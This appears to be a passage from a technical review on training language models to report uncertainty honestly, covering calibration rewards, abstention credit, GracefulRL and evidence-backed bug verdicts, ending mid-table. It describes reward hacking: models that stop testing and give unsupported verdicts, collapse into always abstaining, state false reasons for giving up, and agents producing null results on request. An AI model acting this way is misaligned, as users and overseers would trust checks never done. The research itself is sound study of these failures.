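A report that says the evidence is evenly balanced scores almost as well as the ideal report, while one that expresses false certainty scores much worse. This method therefore rewards inconclusive results fairly, whether or not readers like them.

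The researchers first trained Llama 2 7B to imitate summaries that included confidence statements. To make these summaries, they sampled many paragraphs on each topic and had another model summarise them, basing the confidence statements on how often each claim appeared. They then used reinforcement learning to reward Llama 2 7B based on a simulated reader's forecasts. They compared the resulting model with a version trained only to give correct answers, using human readers who were told to ignore what they already knew.

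| Training | Accuracy of readers' forecasts | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for correct answers | 59.6% | 0.404 |
| First stage only | 57.4% | 0.163 |
| Both stages | 60.1% | 0.116 |

After both stages, readers' top answers were about as accurate as with the comparison model, but readers could judge much better when to trust those answers. Most of this improvement came in the first stage, before any reward for helping readers.

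The gains were smaller on unfamiliar subjects. For biomedical questions, the calibration error with a simulated reader was 0.342, compared with 0.620 for the model trained on correct answers. In biographies, the model also tended to make less precise claims, which are more likely to be true but may be less useful. Many of its confidence statements were percentages, so the results provide little evidence of how people would interpret vaguer phrases such as "fairly sure".

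### Simulated readers and real ones

Both methods used simulated readers in training, as did the future-turn labels for clarifying questions and a later method for models that predict which of two images people prefer. In that later method, from *Listener-Rewarded Thinking in VLMs for Image Preferences* (2025), a simulated listener sees the model's reasoning without its final choice. The model receives a reward of 0.5 for a correct choice and up to 0.25 more if its reasoning leads the listener to the right image. This improved accuracy, but a simulated listener may find different arguments convincing than a person would.

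Shu and colleagues measured how much this matters by asking volunteers whether a person or an AI had written a short social media post. A model gave the volunteers hints, such as to look for informal language, but no verdict. Over four months, 2,452 volunteers made 21,263 decisions with these hints and were right 51.3% of the time, barely better than chance.

The researchers used these decisions to train a simulator of human readers. They then trained Qwen 3.6 to write hints, with a reward based on the logarithm of the simulated probability that a reader would decide correctly. For comparison, they trained a second simulator on the same number of decisions by an AI playing a reader, and a third model on an AI judge's preferences between hints. In a randomised experiment, 693 new volunteers used hints from these models and one other.

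| What the training was based on | Estimated accuracy of human readers |
|---|---|
| Human decisions | 63.7% |
| Decisions by an AI playing a reader | 55.1% |
| An AI judge's preferences | 51.0% |

Using real decisions made a difference of 8.6 percentage points. The AI stand-in was a poor substitute because it could already recognise much of the AI writing, and was right 76.4% of the time. Its decisions were therefore little help in finding which hints help someone who cannot recognise AI writing. An AI reader of research reports could have the same problem if it already knew whether a program had a bug, or could spot a weak test that a user would miss.

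The AI judge's preferences were even less useful. When an AI had written the post, the judge still chose hints that suggested a human author in over 83% of cases.

Human data did not make the hints a good substitute for the model's own opinion. A reader shown the AI stand-in's verdicts would probably have done better by adopting them than by following the best hints. The result also covers only one narrow task, with volunteers from a website about detecting fake media. Collecting thousands of decisions for every kind of report would be expensive, and each decision must be scored against a known answer, which most open research questions lack.

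## Rewards for abstaining and for stated confidence

Developers who already know the correct answers to their training questions can reward honest uncertainty without a judge or a reader. They can reward the model for abstaining, for example by saying "I don't know", or have it state a confidence and score that number against the answer key. In theory, either method can make honesty the highest-scoring strategy. In practice, several models rewarded for abstaining learned to abstain on every question, while training on stated confidence has so far been more stable.

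### Why guessing beats "I don't know"

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for any other reply, including "I don't know" or a clarifying question. Outcome rewards use the same scoring. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that under this scoring a guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average and abstaining earns none, so guessing is better however small p is.

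Kalai and colleagues focus mostly on benchmarks, because developers tend to keep the models and methods that score well on them. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but under its grading instructions "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing made-up facts.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. On accuracy alone, o4-mini is slightly ahead, although it was wrong almost three times as often. If each right answer earned one point, deducting 0.05 points for each wrong answer would reverse the order.

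### Credit for abstaining and penalties for errors

Suppose a model's best answer has a 30% chance of being right. The table compares the average reward for giving that answer with the reward for abstaining.

| Reward design | Answering | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for a right answer, 0 otherwise | 0.3 | 0 |
| The same, with 0.4 for abstaining | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 1 for a right answer, −3 for a wrong one, 0 for abstaining | −1.8 | 0 |

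The middle row is a three-level reward. Its credit for abstaining, c, can also apply to other fallbacks, which are safe actions a model takes instead of a risky attempt, such as undoing its changes or handing the task over. Answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the chance of success is above c.

The last row follows a proposal by Kalai and colleagues to give the model a confidence target, t. The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake costs t/(1 − t) points. Answering then earns p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) on average, which is positive only when p is above t. A target of 0.75 means a penalty of 3. (The 2025 paper gives the penalty as 2 in one place, which contradicts its own formula.)

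Giving credit for abstaining is equivalent to penalising wrong answers. If a right answer earns 1, abstaining 0.75 and a wrong answer 0, subtracting 0.75 from each reward and dividing by 0.25 gives 1, 0 and −3. GRPO subtracts the group's average, so the shift doesn't affect training, and the scaling only changes the reward's weight relative to other terms, such as a drift penalty. Evidence about one design therefore mostly applies to the other.

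The model needs information about a penalty to adjust to it. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) call a question with stated scoring rules an "open rubric" question. They argue that no single penalty suits every use, because a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for a lift.

Kalai and colleagues tested this on SimpleQA with four leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models abstained more when the stated penalty was higher, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four still scored below zero, so each would have done better by refusing every question. They also tested a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. The safeguard lowered accuracy under ordinary scoring, which would discourage a developer from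 using it, but with open rubrics it improved the score at every penalty. These tests used finished models, so they do not show what happens when developers train on such rewards.

### Scoring stated confidence

Abstaining is all or nothing, but a model can also give its best answer and say how likely it is to be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train models to do this with a method they call reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The reward is correctness minus the squared error of the stated confidence:

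reward = y − (q − y)²

Here q is the stated confidence, and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is

p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last form shows that misstating the confidence lowers the expected reward by (q − p)², so the model does best with q = p, which gives an expected reward of p². Because p² increases with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. In the 30% example, the expected reward is 0.09 for an honest statement and 2p − 1, or −0.4, for full confidence. A stated confidence of zero gives a reward of 0 whether the answer is right or wrong, so it works like abstaining. An honest statement never does worse than that on average.

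The correctness term is essential. Damani and colleagues cite two earlier methods that used only a scoring rule, one based on squared error and the other on a clipped logarithm. With squared error alone, a model that accurately states its probability p of being correct receives an average reward of −p(1 − p), which is −0.21 when p is 30%. It could receive 0 by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence.

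Adding a correctness term does not fix every proper scoring rule. With an unclipped logarithmic score, the penalty for honest uncertainty can outweigh the point for being right. In the 30% example, an honest attempt would score 0.30 − 0.61 = −0.31, again less than the 0 for a deliberate mistake. By this calculation, an honest attempt scores higher than a deliberate mistake only above about 65% confidence. Band and colleagues' logarithmic reward avoids this problem because it scores the probability that readers give to the true answer, so a deliberate mistake gains nothing.

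### How well confidence training works

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of the needed paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third. They also trained a version on mathematics. The table compares RLCR with an ordinary outcome reward. In the last column, 0.5 is again chance level.

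| Test | Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | Confidence separates right from wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Outcome only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Six other datasets, after HotpotQA training | Outcome only | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Six other datasets, after HotpotQA training | RLCR | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Mathematics | Outcome only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 |
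| Mathematics | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 |

RLCR made confidence much more informative and barely reduced accuracy. The last column also improved, so RLCR did more than lower confidence in general.

Most of the improvement came from the reward, not from prompting the model to analyse its uncertainty. When the researchers gave the outcome-trained model such a prompt, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model reached 0.09 even without the analysis.

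A separate model trained to predict which answers were right did nearly as well on HotpotQA, with a calibration error of 0.07, and was better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones on mathematics (0.78), but this approach requires running two large models. RLCR's calibration error on unfamiliar datasets is still large, at 0.21, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be true.

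Later work suggests that RLCR can reduce accuracy. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) used it to train a 4B model on competition mathematics. The model's accuracy peaked at around step 400 and then declined, while its calibration kept improving. A 1.7B model ended up using only the confidence values 0, 0.1 and 0.2.

The formula may explain this. Improving an answer's chance of being right from 10% to 20% adds 0.10 to an ordinary outcome reward but only 0.03 to the RLCR reward, so RLCR gives the model little reason to improve on hard problems.

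### A null result as the right answer

These rewards treat a null result as an answer rather than an abstention. If a program has no bug according to the answer key, "no bug" is correct and earns full credit. The danger is that a model can also give this answer without checking the program.

Suppose half of all programs contain a bug, and a careful search finds the bug in 80% of those. The answer "no bug" is then right 83% of the time when the search finds nothing, and half the time when there was no search. The table gives the average reward over all programs, assuming the model picks the reply with the highest expected reward.

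| Reward | Careful search | No search | Best reply without a search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 0.90 | 0.50 | "No bug" |
| 0.4 for abstaining | 0.90 | 0.50 | "No bug" |
| Penalty of 3 for errors | 0.60 | 0 | Abstain |
| RLCR | 0.82 | 0.25 | "No bug", with 50% confidence |

Under the first two rewards, a model that skips the search scores best by presenting a coin-toss guess as a finding. A large enough penalty makes it abstain. Under RLCR, it can still give a verdict but scores best by stating 50% confidence in it, so a reader could distinguish that verdict from a null result reported with 83% confidence after a careful search.

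Another weakness of credit for abstaining is that the model gets the same reward whether it gives up at once or after hours of work. If c is 0.4, a model with a 10% chance of success gains nothing by working until its chance is 35%, because abstaining still has a higher expected reward than answering. Under RLCR, the same work would raise its expected reward from 0.01 to 0.12.

### When models learn only to stop

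Three-level rewards can fail even when attempting the task would eventually earn a higher reward. Arora and colleagues built a maze in which a small neural network could head for a distant goal, for a reward of 1, or take an always-clear passage to a safe square, for a reward of c. It earned 0 if it hit a wall or ran out of time. Every goal was reachable, so a good enough policy would never need the safe square.

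They trained the network with GRPO and with RLOO, a similar method that compares each attempt's reward with the average of the others. With c at 0.4, both methods produced a policy that always went to the safe square within a few training steps. They then varied c with RLOO. At 0.1, the policy stopped using the safe square and made many errors. At 0.2, it still had some successes but soon stopped improving. At every value they tried from 0.3 upwards, it always went to the safe square.

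The network started with a success rate of about 20%, so a credit of 0.4 made stopping the better choice at first. Training reinforced stopping before the network had learned to solve the maze, and then the network no longer made the attempts it needed to learn from. RLOO failed in the same way when the researchers used it to train language models on mathematics and Minesweeper.

The collapse is hard to reverse because of how the gradient, which sets the direction and size of each update, depends on the policy. Under the ordinary objective, the average reward is P(success) + c × P(fallback). For a simple policy that chooses directly among success, fallback and error, the push towards success is

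P(success) × (1 − average reward)

If the policy stops 99.9% of the time and succeeds 0.1% of the time, with c at 0.4, this push is only 0.0006. Arora and colleagues prove a similar result for language models, that the gradient shrinks towards zero as any one outcome becomes nearly certain. A bonus for varied behaviour did not prevent the collapse in the maze.

### How hard questions silence easy ones

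Che and colleagues showed that a drift penalty's pull also weakens as a model stops answering. They explain how a penalty for errors can stop a model from answering questions it knows. Suppose half the training questions are easy, with a 90% chance of success, and half are hard, with a 20% chance. With a penalty of 4.5, the average reward for answering is 0.45 on an easy question and −3.4 on a hard one. The ideal model would answer only the easy ones.

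But whether a model answers often depends on features that all questions share. If it has not yet learned to tell hard questions from easy ones, the large losses on hard questions make it less likely to answer any question. As it answers less, its average reward rises from about −1.5 towards 0, so the training curve seems to show improvement. With a penalty of 1, answering everything would earn 0.1 on average, and the collapse that Che and colleagues describe would not occur.

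They tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with a mixture of trivia questions on which answering everything would lose points. The model first chose whether to answer or refuse, then wrote an answer if it had chosen to. On 500 questions that it could answer well, its median probability of choosing to answer fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps, in all three runs. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions, and the median stayed at 1.000.

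A single run with a 7B model also collapsed within ten steps. It stayed collapsed for about 6,000 steps and then recovered, although on average it still answered only 65% of the questions it could answer well. The researchers designed both the mixture and the forced choice to test their theory, so the experiments do not show how common the problem is in ordinary training.

Standard GRPO can also change the size of the penalty. Suppose a group contains one answer and seven abstentions, which earn 0. GRPO's scaling turns the answer's reward into +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whether the penalty is 1 or 9. With a penalty of 3, an answer with a 60% chance of being right should lose 0.6 points on average, but after scaling it is reinforced on average. The confidence threshold for answering falls from the intended 75% to 50%. Leaving out the division by the group's standard deviation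 restores the intended penalty but does not prevent the collapse.

*TruthRL* (2025) reports success using GRPO with a three-level reward of this kind, which gave 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. With a right-or-wrong reward, abstentions soon fell to nearly zero, while the three-level reward kept them at a useful level. Abstentions also became rarer in groups that included a correct answer, which suggests the model was learning when to abstain. Che and colleagues see no conflict with their theory, because GRPO's division does not alter a penalty of 1, and answering everything may have earned a positive average reward on *TruthRL*'s training data.

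The starting success rate therefore seems to matter a great deal. Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments included rewarding a model for saying "I don't know" to school mathematics problems, and they saw no collapse when an attempt initially earned more reward on average than abstaining. But when Arora and colleagues kept the credit for abstaining below the model's current success rate, abstentions eventually almost disappeared in both language models they tested.

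### A different objective for fallbacks

Arora and colleagues' solution, GracefulRL, keeps the three outcomes but replaces the average reward with

(1 − c) × log P(success) + c × log P(no error)

"No error" means either a success or a fallback. When c is 0, only success counts, and when c is 1, only avoiding errors counts. The logarithm makes rare successes matter more because its slope is 1/P(success), which cancels the small factor that made the ordinary push towards success vanish. For the policy that stops 99.9% of the time, the push is now about 0.6 instead of 0.0006.

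In training, the method has to estimate these probabilities from a group of attempts. Take eight attempts with one success, three fallbacks and four errors, and set c to 0.4. The calculation, without the smoothing constant that the researchers sometimes add, has three steps:

1. Divide the weight on success, 0.6, among the successes. The one success gets all of it.
2. Divide the weight on avoiding errors, 0.4, among the four attempts without an error. Each gets 0.1, so the success has 0.7 in total, each fallback has 0.1 and each error has 0.
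3. Subtract the group's average, which is 0.125.

The table compares the result with the ordinary calculation, which subtracts the average reward of 0.275. The last column shows what would happen under GracefulRL if the successful attempt had been an error.

| Outcome | Ordinary reward minus the average | GracefulRL | GracefulRL, no success in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | +0.725 | +0.575 | – |
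| Fallback | +0.125 | −0.025 | +0.083 |
| Error | −0.275 | −0.125 | −0.050 |

The ordinary method reinforces fallbacks here because only one of the five real attempts succeeded, and that 20% success rate is below the credit of 0.4. GracefulRL slightly discourages them because the one success shows that success is possible. When a group contains a success, GracefulRL reinforces fallbacks only if the share of attempts without an error is below c, and in this group that share is 50%. When no attempt succeeds, it reinforces fallbacks as the best outcome available.

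The drawback of this protection is that GracefulRL's objective can favour attempting a problem when stopping would earn a higher average reward. If a problem always has a 30% chance of success (p = 0.3) and c is 0.4, the average reward is highest when the model always stops, but the objective is highest when it attempts the problem 86% of the time. In general, the objective is highest at an attempt rate of (1 − c)/(1 − p), capped at 100%. Groups with no success push the model to stop more often than this on very hard problems, but c is still not the confidence at which the model will start to answer.

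### How well GracefulRL works

For the mathematics experiments, Arora and colleagues trained each model on five values of c at once, adding an instruction to each problem on how cautious to be. At c = 0 the instruction was to attempt every problem, and at c = 0.8 it was to avoid guessing. On AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, the most cautious setting reduced the 4B model's error rate from 79.1% to 8.9%, while its success rate fell by only 3.1 percentage points.

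Almost all the errors it avoided therefore became abstentions, with little loss of correct answers. But the model still guessed more than its nominal reward justified. At the cautious setting, its success rate was at most 17.8%, so no more than two-thirds of the answers it gave were right, whereas a credit of 0.8 for abstaining justifies answering only with at least 80% confidence. A model that always said "I don't know" would have earned 0.80 per problem, while this one earned at most 0.76. The result is impressive mainly because a model that solves some problems is more useful than one that solves none, which the nominal reward does not reflect at this setting.

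GracefulRL also had more successes at the same error rate than an RLCR model that abstained whenever its stated confidence was below a chosen threshold. This comparison may understate what RLCR can do, because the researchers used the 4B model from step 800, after its accuracy on AIME had peaked.

The caution partly carried over to other subjects. On AbstentionBench, a set of unanswerable and underspecified questions from fields such as history and medicine, the model's abstention score rose from 0.472 at c = 0.2 to 0.677 at c = 0.8. This score combines how often the model abstained when it should have with how often its abstentions were justified. An ordinary instruction-following model of the same size scored 0.590.

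In Minesweeper, a fallback meant running out of turns without hitting a mine or clearing the board. With no credit for this, the model won 67.4% of games and hit a mine in 17.0%. With c = 0.5 credit, it won 77.4% and hit a mine in 6.0%. The researchers suggest that learning to play safely led the model to positions that were easier to win from. Without the credit, errors became much more common late in the game, when a risky move was often the only remaining chance of a reward.

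The trained models' outputs often included a reason for abstaining, such as a mistake found in the reasoning. These reasons may not be accurate. One model's stated reason for giving up was that it could not finish "within the time allowed", although the standard prompt set no time limit. The reward depended only on the outcome, so it was the same whether or not the stated reason was true.

GracefulRL can still collapse. In the maze at c = 0.8, policies trained with 16 or 32 attempts per group ended up always stopping, and only those trained with 64 kept some successes. The proof that the gradient does not vanish covers the average update, but an actual group pushes the policy towards success only if it contains a successful attempt. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, 99% of groups of eight will contain no successes. Arora and colleagues did not test coding agents or other long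 tasks, where large groups need a lot of compute.

### Training confidence and abstaining later

Che and colleagues avoid the collapse by removing abstention from training. The model answers every training question and reports its confidence. After training, the developer has it abstain when its confidence falls below a chosen threshold. The model cannot learn to abstain all the time because abstaining is not an option during training. Developers can also choose different thresholds for different uses without retraining the model.

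Their reward resembles RLCR's but gives more weight to correctness. When that weight is 2 and the model states its confidence honestly, the reward averages 1 + p + p², where p is the answer's chance of being right. Raising p from 10% to 20% adds 0.13, compared with 0.03 under RLCR, which should help prevent the loss of accuracy that Arora and colleagues saw. Any weight above 1 ensures that a better answer always earns noticeably more, even when p is close to zero.

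On the same mixture that had led the 1.5B model to stop answering, this training raised the share of questions it answered from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy from 43% to 69%. A 7B model ended up answering 98% of questions, with 94% accuracy. However, the confidence came from a simple calculation on the model's internal activations, not from its written words, so the experiment does not show that the model would tell a user how sure it was.

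A confidence threshold suits single answers better than long tasks. An agent that has deleted a file cannot undo the damage by reporting 30% confidence afterwards. It has to decide at each step whether to go on. Arora and colleagues argue that the model must learn the fallback for such decisions.

### The need for an answer key

All these rewards depend on a judgement of which answers are right. A model trained with RLCR learns the chance that its answer matches the key, which differs from the chance that the answer is true if the key is faulty. The HotpotQA experiments counted an answer as right only if it matched the expected text exactly, so a model would learn to lower its confidence in correct answers that it might phrase differently from the key. If an AI judge replaces the key, the model learns how likely the judge is to approve. Che and colleagues limit their claims to grading by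 a program, partly because a judge that gives credit for hedged wording would weaken the incentive to report confidence honestly.

Ambiguous questions are a problem even with a good answer key. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks about phones and means landlines, while the model answers about mobile phones. A grader whose key accepts only the landline reading would mark that answer wrong, and training would lower the model's stated confidence. A user who sees a low confidence score can infer that the answer may be wrong, but not that the question had two meanings.

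Many open research questions have no answer key. Developers can train on questions whose answers they know and hide some of the evidence, as Damani and colleagues did, hoping the model will be equally honest about questions nobody has answered. Their results on unfamiliar datasets suggest this would only partly work. For null results, even building the answer key can be difficult. For example, passing tests can't prove that a program has no bugs, however many are run, although a single failing test proves that it has one.

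## Requiring evidence for a negative verdict

Since tests cannot prove that a program has no bugs, rewarding "no bug found" without checking it also rewards models that never looked. Developers can give larger rewards for verdicts that come with evidence, but past a certain point this teaches models to raise false alarms. Where proof is impossible, developers can still measure how often a search finds known problems, and check records that the model did not write.

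### Verdicts without a search

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Verdict*, trained a 35B model to judge solutions to programming contest problems. The model could write and run its own tests before giving a verdict. In a diagnostic run, the reward depended only on whether the verdict matched the official judge's, and the model largely stopped testing. Its average tool calls per solution fell from 4.9 to below one, and the share of attempts without tool use rose from 45% to over 70%. The training reward rose, but accuracy on separate solutions stayed between 56% and 58%.

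The easy verdict here was "buggy", because 85% of the training programs had failed the official tests. If most had been correct, the same reward would have favoured saying "no bug" without checking.

Deng and colleagues then gave the model most of the reward for rejecting a program only if it produced a counterexample, an input that makes the program fail. The model had to write a short generator that prints this input.

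| What the model gives for a faulty program | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Only the verdict that the program is faulty | 0.05 |
| A generator that runs | 0.10 |
| A generator that prints a legal input | 0.20 |
| An input that breaks the program | 0.95 |
| The same, with the right type of failure | 1.00 |

Rejecting every program without evidence would now earn about 0.04 on average, down from 0.85. The trained model, Arbiter, found working counterexamples for 62.7% of faulty programs, up from 40.6%. On a set of correct and faulty programs, its verdict accuracy rose from 71.4% to 87.4%.

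A correct verdict of "accepted" still earned the full 1.00 without evidence, since there was no counterexample to ask for. Accepting a program that failed the official tests earned nothing, which kept "accepted" from becoming the easy answer. The researchers also tried subtracting 0.5 for each such mistake, but left this penalty out of the final method. On hard problems, it raised the share of "accepted" verdicts that were right from 78% to 81%, but lowered the share of correct programs that the model accepted from 77% to 63%.

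### The payoff threshold

Many developers have only weak tests, which make "no bug" look right whenever they miss the bug. Bottman and Oblomkov studied the extreme case, in which the reward never checks that verdict. They gave small models short Python functions, half of them correct and half with a single change that introduced a bug. The model answered "correct" or "buggy", and had to support "buggy" with a counterexample. A checker ran the counterexample on the function and on a correct reference version, and accepted it if the reference ran without error and the function did something different. The reward was

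- b for "correct", whether or not the function had a bug
- r for "buggy" with a working counterexample
- 0 for "buggy" without one

On a buggy function, "correct" always earns b. If the model's counterexamples work with probability p, "buggy" earns pr on average. In a group of n answers, k of which are "correct", subtracting the group's average reward gives these expected scores:

"correct": (n − k)/n × (b − pr)

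"buggy": k/n × (pr − b)

Whatever the mix of answers, training reinforces the honest verdict if pr is greater than b. Honest verdicts should therefore survive when

pr/b > 1

One of the models, a 3B coding model, wrote working counterexamples 73.5% of the time before this training. With b set at 0.3, r has to be above 0.3/0.735, or about 0.41. The table compares a value of r just below this threshold with one well above it.

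| | r = 0.388 | r = 0.817 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for calling a buggy function correct | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| Average reward for calling it buggy (pr) | 0.285 | 0.600 |
| pr/b | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Score of "buggy" in an evenly split group | −0.007 | +0.150 |
| Buggy functions called buggy, before training | 66% | 66% |
| After 10 steps | 22% | 51% |
| After 100 steps | 0% | 74% |

Bottman and Oblomkov tested the threshold in seven settings, including a second coding model, logic puzzles and abstention on school mathematics. No run with pr/b above 1 collapsed, which they define as giving honest verdicts on 20% or fewer of the relevant items. Some runs with pr/b slightly below 1 also avoided collapse. The evidence on code is thin, because each setting had only one run and they could only locate the threshold between 0.95 and 2. The models had at most 3.8B parameters.

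The threshold also depends on the version of GRPO. These experiments left out the usual division by the group's standard deviation. For one of the logic models, the researchers calculate that including this division would lower the threshold from 1 to about 0.77, but they did not test this.

The experiment counts every "correct" verdict on a buggy function as a bluff, which is a little harsh because the models had no way to reply "I looked and found nothing" and usually stated the verdict before the counterexample. The experiment therefore shows which verdict the reward favours. The falling tool use in the contest experiment is better evidence that a model stopped searching.

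### Correct programs and the ceiling

The threshold ignores the functions that really are correct. On these, "correct" earns b and "buggy" earns nothing, so training pushes the model towards "correct". Some of this push carries over to buggy functions, because the model uses the same word for both. Bottman and Oblomkov derive an approximate condition for a training step to make honest verdicts more common:

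p̃r/b > 1 + κ, where κ = s × (W_o × c) / (W_t × b)

- p̃ is the success rate of counterexamples, weighted towards buggy functions on which the model still gives both verdicts.
- W_t and W_o measure how undecided the model is about buggy and correct functions, respectively.
- c is the reward lost by calling a correct function buggy, which equals b in the code experiments.
- s measures how strongly an update on correct functions affects the verdict on buggy ones.

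For the 3B coding model, p̃ was 0.67, s was 0.89 and W_o/W_t was 1.04, so κ was about 0.92. With r at 0.817, the left side is 1.82, just below the required 1.92. Honest verdicts should therefore fall at first, and they did, from 66% to 50%. As the model becomes sure about the correct functions, W_o shrinks and so does κ. The simple threshold then determines where the run ends, if the model is still producing counterexamples. Honest verdicts later recovered to 74%.

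Removing the correct functions from the training data removes κ. When the researchers tried this at pr/b = 1.25, the model called 92% of buggy functions buggy after 10 steps, compared with 26% in the ordinary run. But by step 30, it also called every correct function buggy.

A high payoff for "buggy" has a similar side effect even when training includes correct functions, because the push towards "buggy" carries over to them. The researchers predicted from measurements taken before training that accuracy on correct functions would start to fall at a pr/b of about 2.2. The table shows the results for both models on functions kept out of training.

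| pr/b | 3B coding model: buggy called buggy | Correct called correct | Phi-3.5-mini: buggy called buggy | Correct called correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66% | 80% | 65% | 74% |
| 0.95 | 0% | 100% | 3% | 100% |
| 1.25 | 39% | 97% | 49% | 94% |
| 2 | 74% | 79% | 66% | 78% |
| 3 | 93% | 45% | 87% | 52% |

These results are after 100 training steps, or 200 for Phi-3.5-mini at a ratio of 1.25. At a ratio of 3, both models called about half of the correct functions buggy. The results fit the predicted ceiling, but its exact location is unclear because there were no runs between 2 and 3.

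Even the best ratio improved overall judgment only slightly. At a ratio of 2, the average of the two columns rose from 73% before training to 77% for the coding model, and from 70% to 72% for Phi-3.5-mini. The reward mainly changed which verdict the models preferred. A developer who looked only at how many bugs the models caught would have chosen the ratio of 3 and missed the false alarms.

### Negative verdicts with proofs

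Some negative verdicts can carry a certificate, which is evidence that a checker can test. Bottman and Oblomkov demonstrate this with Datalog, a simple logic language in which a task consists of known facts, rules and a goal. The question is whether the goal follows from the facts. Suppose A and B are facts, and the rules are:

- C follows from A and B.
- D follows from F.
- E follows from F.

To show that the goal, D, does not follow, the model lists everything that does, namely A, B and C. The checker confirms that the list contains the facts, that no rule adds anything to it, and that D is not on it, so no chain of rules can derive D from the facts. If the second rule said that D follows from C, the checker would reject the list because it contains C but not D.

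This works because the task has a limited number of possible conclusions. Similarly, if a program has few possible inputs, a developer can run it on all of them. Most programs have too many inputs for this, but a model can still prove a narrower claim, such as that no input of up to four characters causes a crash.

When a model can support either verdict with a certificate, training can reward only valid certificates. Models trained this way on Datalog gave the honest verdict on 90% to 99.5% of the tasks where the goal did not follow. In their other experiments, the researchers deliberately gave a reward of b for claiming without proof that the goal follows, and r for answering "does not follow" with a valid list. A model therefore needed evidence to earn r for a null result, but was guaranteed b for a false positive claim.

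Models that collapsed under this reward stopped reporting the difference between the two kinds of task, but their internal activations still seemed to contain it. The researchers trained a simple classifier on one model's activations before reinforcement learning, then applied it unchanged to ten collapsed versions of that model. In 92% to 99% of random pairs, the classifier scored the task whose goal followed higher than the one whose goal did not.

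### Checked and random payment

Because p rises during training, a run that starts slightly below the threshold can recover if pr/b passes 1 before the model stops producing evidence. To isolate this effect, Bottman and Oblomkov compared the checker with a lottery that paid r for a random share of honest verdicts, whether or not the evidence was valid. The share equalled the model's starting success rate, so both rewards had the same expected value at the start, but under the lottery the model gained nothing from better evidence.

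The table shows the share of honest verdicts at the end of the Datalog runs. A two-level task needs a proof with two levels of rules, and a three-level task needs a proof with three.

| Task | pr/b at the start | Checker | Lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-level | 0.80 | 0% in three runs | 0% in one run |
| Two-level | 0.93 | 35% and 76% | 0% in one run |
| Two-level | 0.95 | 68–85% in four runs | 0–1% in four runs |
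| Three-level | 0.92 | 20–47% in three runs | 0–0.2% in three runs |
| Two-level | 1.07 | 94% and 96% | 87% in one run |

At a ratio of 0.95, the success rate in the checked runs rose from 0.77 to about 0.87, which raised pr/b above 1. The improvement was not enough to save the runs at 0.80. With a very generous lottery (a ratio of 3), the model kept giving honest verdicts, but only 77% of its lists were valid, compared with 87% under the checker. Rewarding a model for the appearance of evidence can therefore keep it producing lists without making the evidence in them any better.

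The researchers also propose a schedule, tested only on Datalog, that starts with a high reward and lowers it once p has risen. For two-level tasks, they trained the model for 100 steps at a ratio of 3, then cut r to a level that would have given the original model a ratio of 0.95. Because the trained model's success rate was 0.866, the actual ratio was 1.06, and the model stayed 89% to 99% honest for another 100 steps. Models trained at the lower reward from the start fell to between 6% and 48% honest before recovering.

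For three-level tasks, the generous phase rewarded only valid certificates and raised p from 0.66 to 0.77. After the reward was cut, three runs stayed at least 67% honest and ended at 78% to 82%, while models trained at the lower reward from the start ended at 20% to 47%. All three runs began from the same improved model, so the schedule's benefit is less certain than it would be after three independent successes.

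A developer who uses the schedule should therefore measure p on the current model before cutting r. The generous phase must also use the checker. When the researchers used the lottery in that phase instead, the two-level model's success rate did not rise, and after the same cut its honesty dropped to 29% before recovering to 83%.

### Power and equivalence tests

Because a null result cannot be proved, statisticians ask how likely the study was to detect an effect of a given size, which they call its power. A reward for null results should depend on power, because rewarding "no significant effect" favours studies with low power. Suppose the true effect is zero and 0.2 is the smallest effect that matters. A study with a standard error of 0.30 will find no significant effect 95% of the time, but it can never pass an equivalence test. To pass, its 90% interval would have to fit between −0.2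 and 0.2, a range 0.4 wide, and the interval is almost 1 wide. Rewarding a passed equivalence test therefore gives an agent a reason to collect more data.

In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) show how easily an agent can produce a null result on request. They gave two agents data from the same US health survey. One had to find evidence that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other had to find no correlation. Both could vary which people to include and what to adjust for, but their choices had to be defensible. The table gives the estimated change on a depression scale from 0 to 27 for each additional 10 nmol/L of vitamin D.

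| Instruction | Estimate | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
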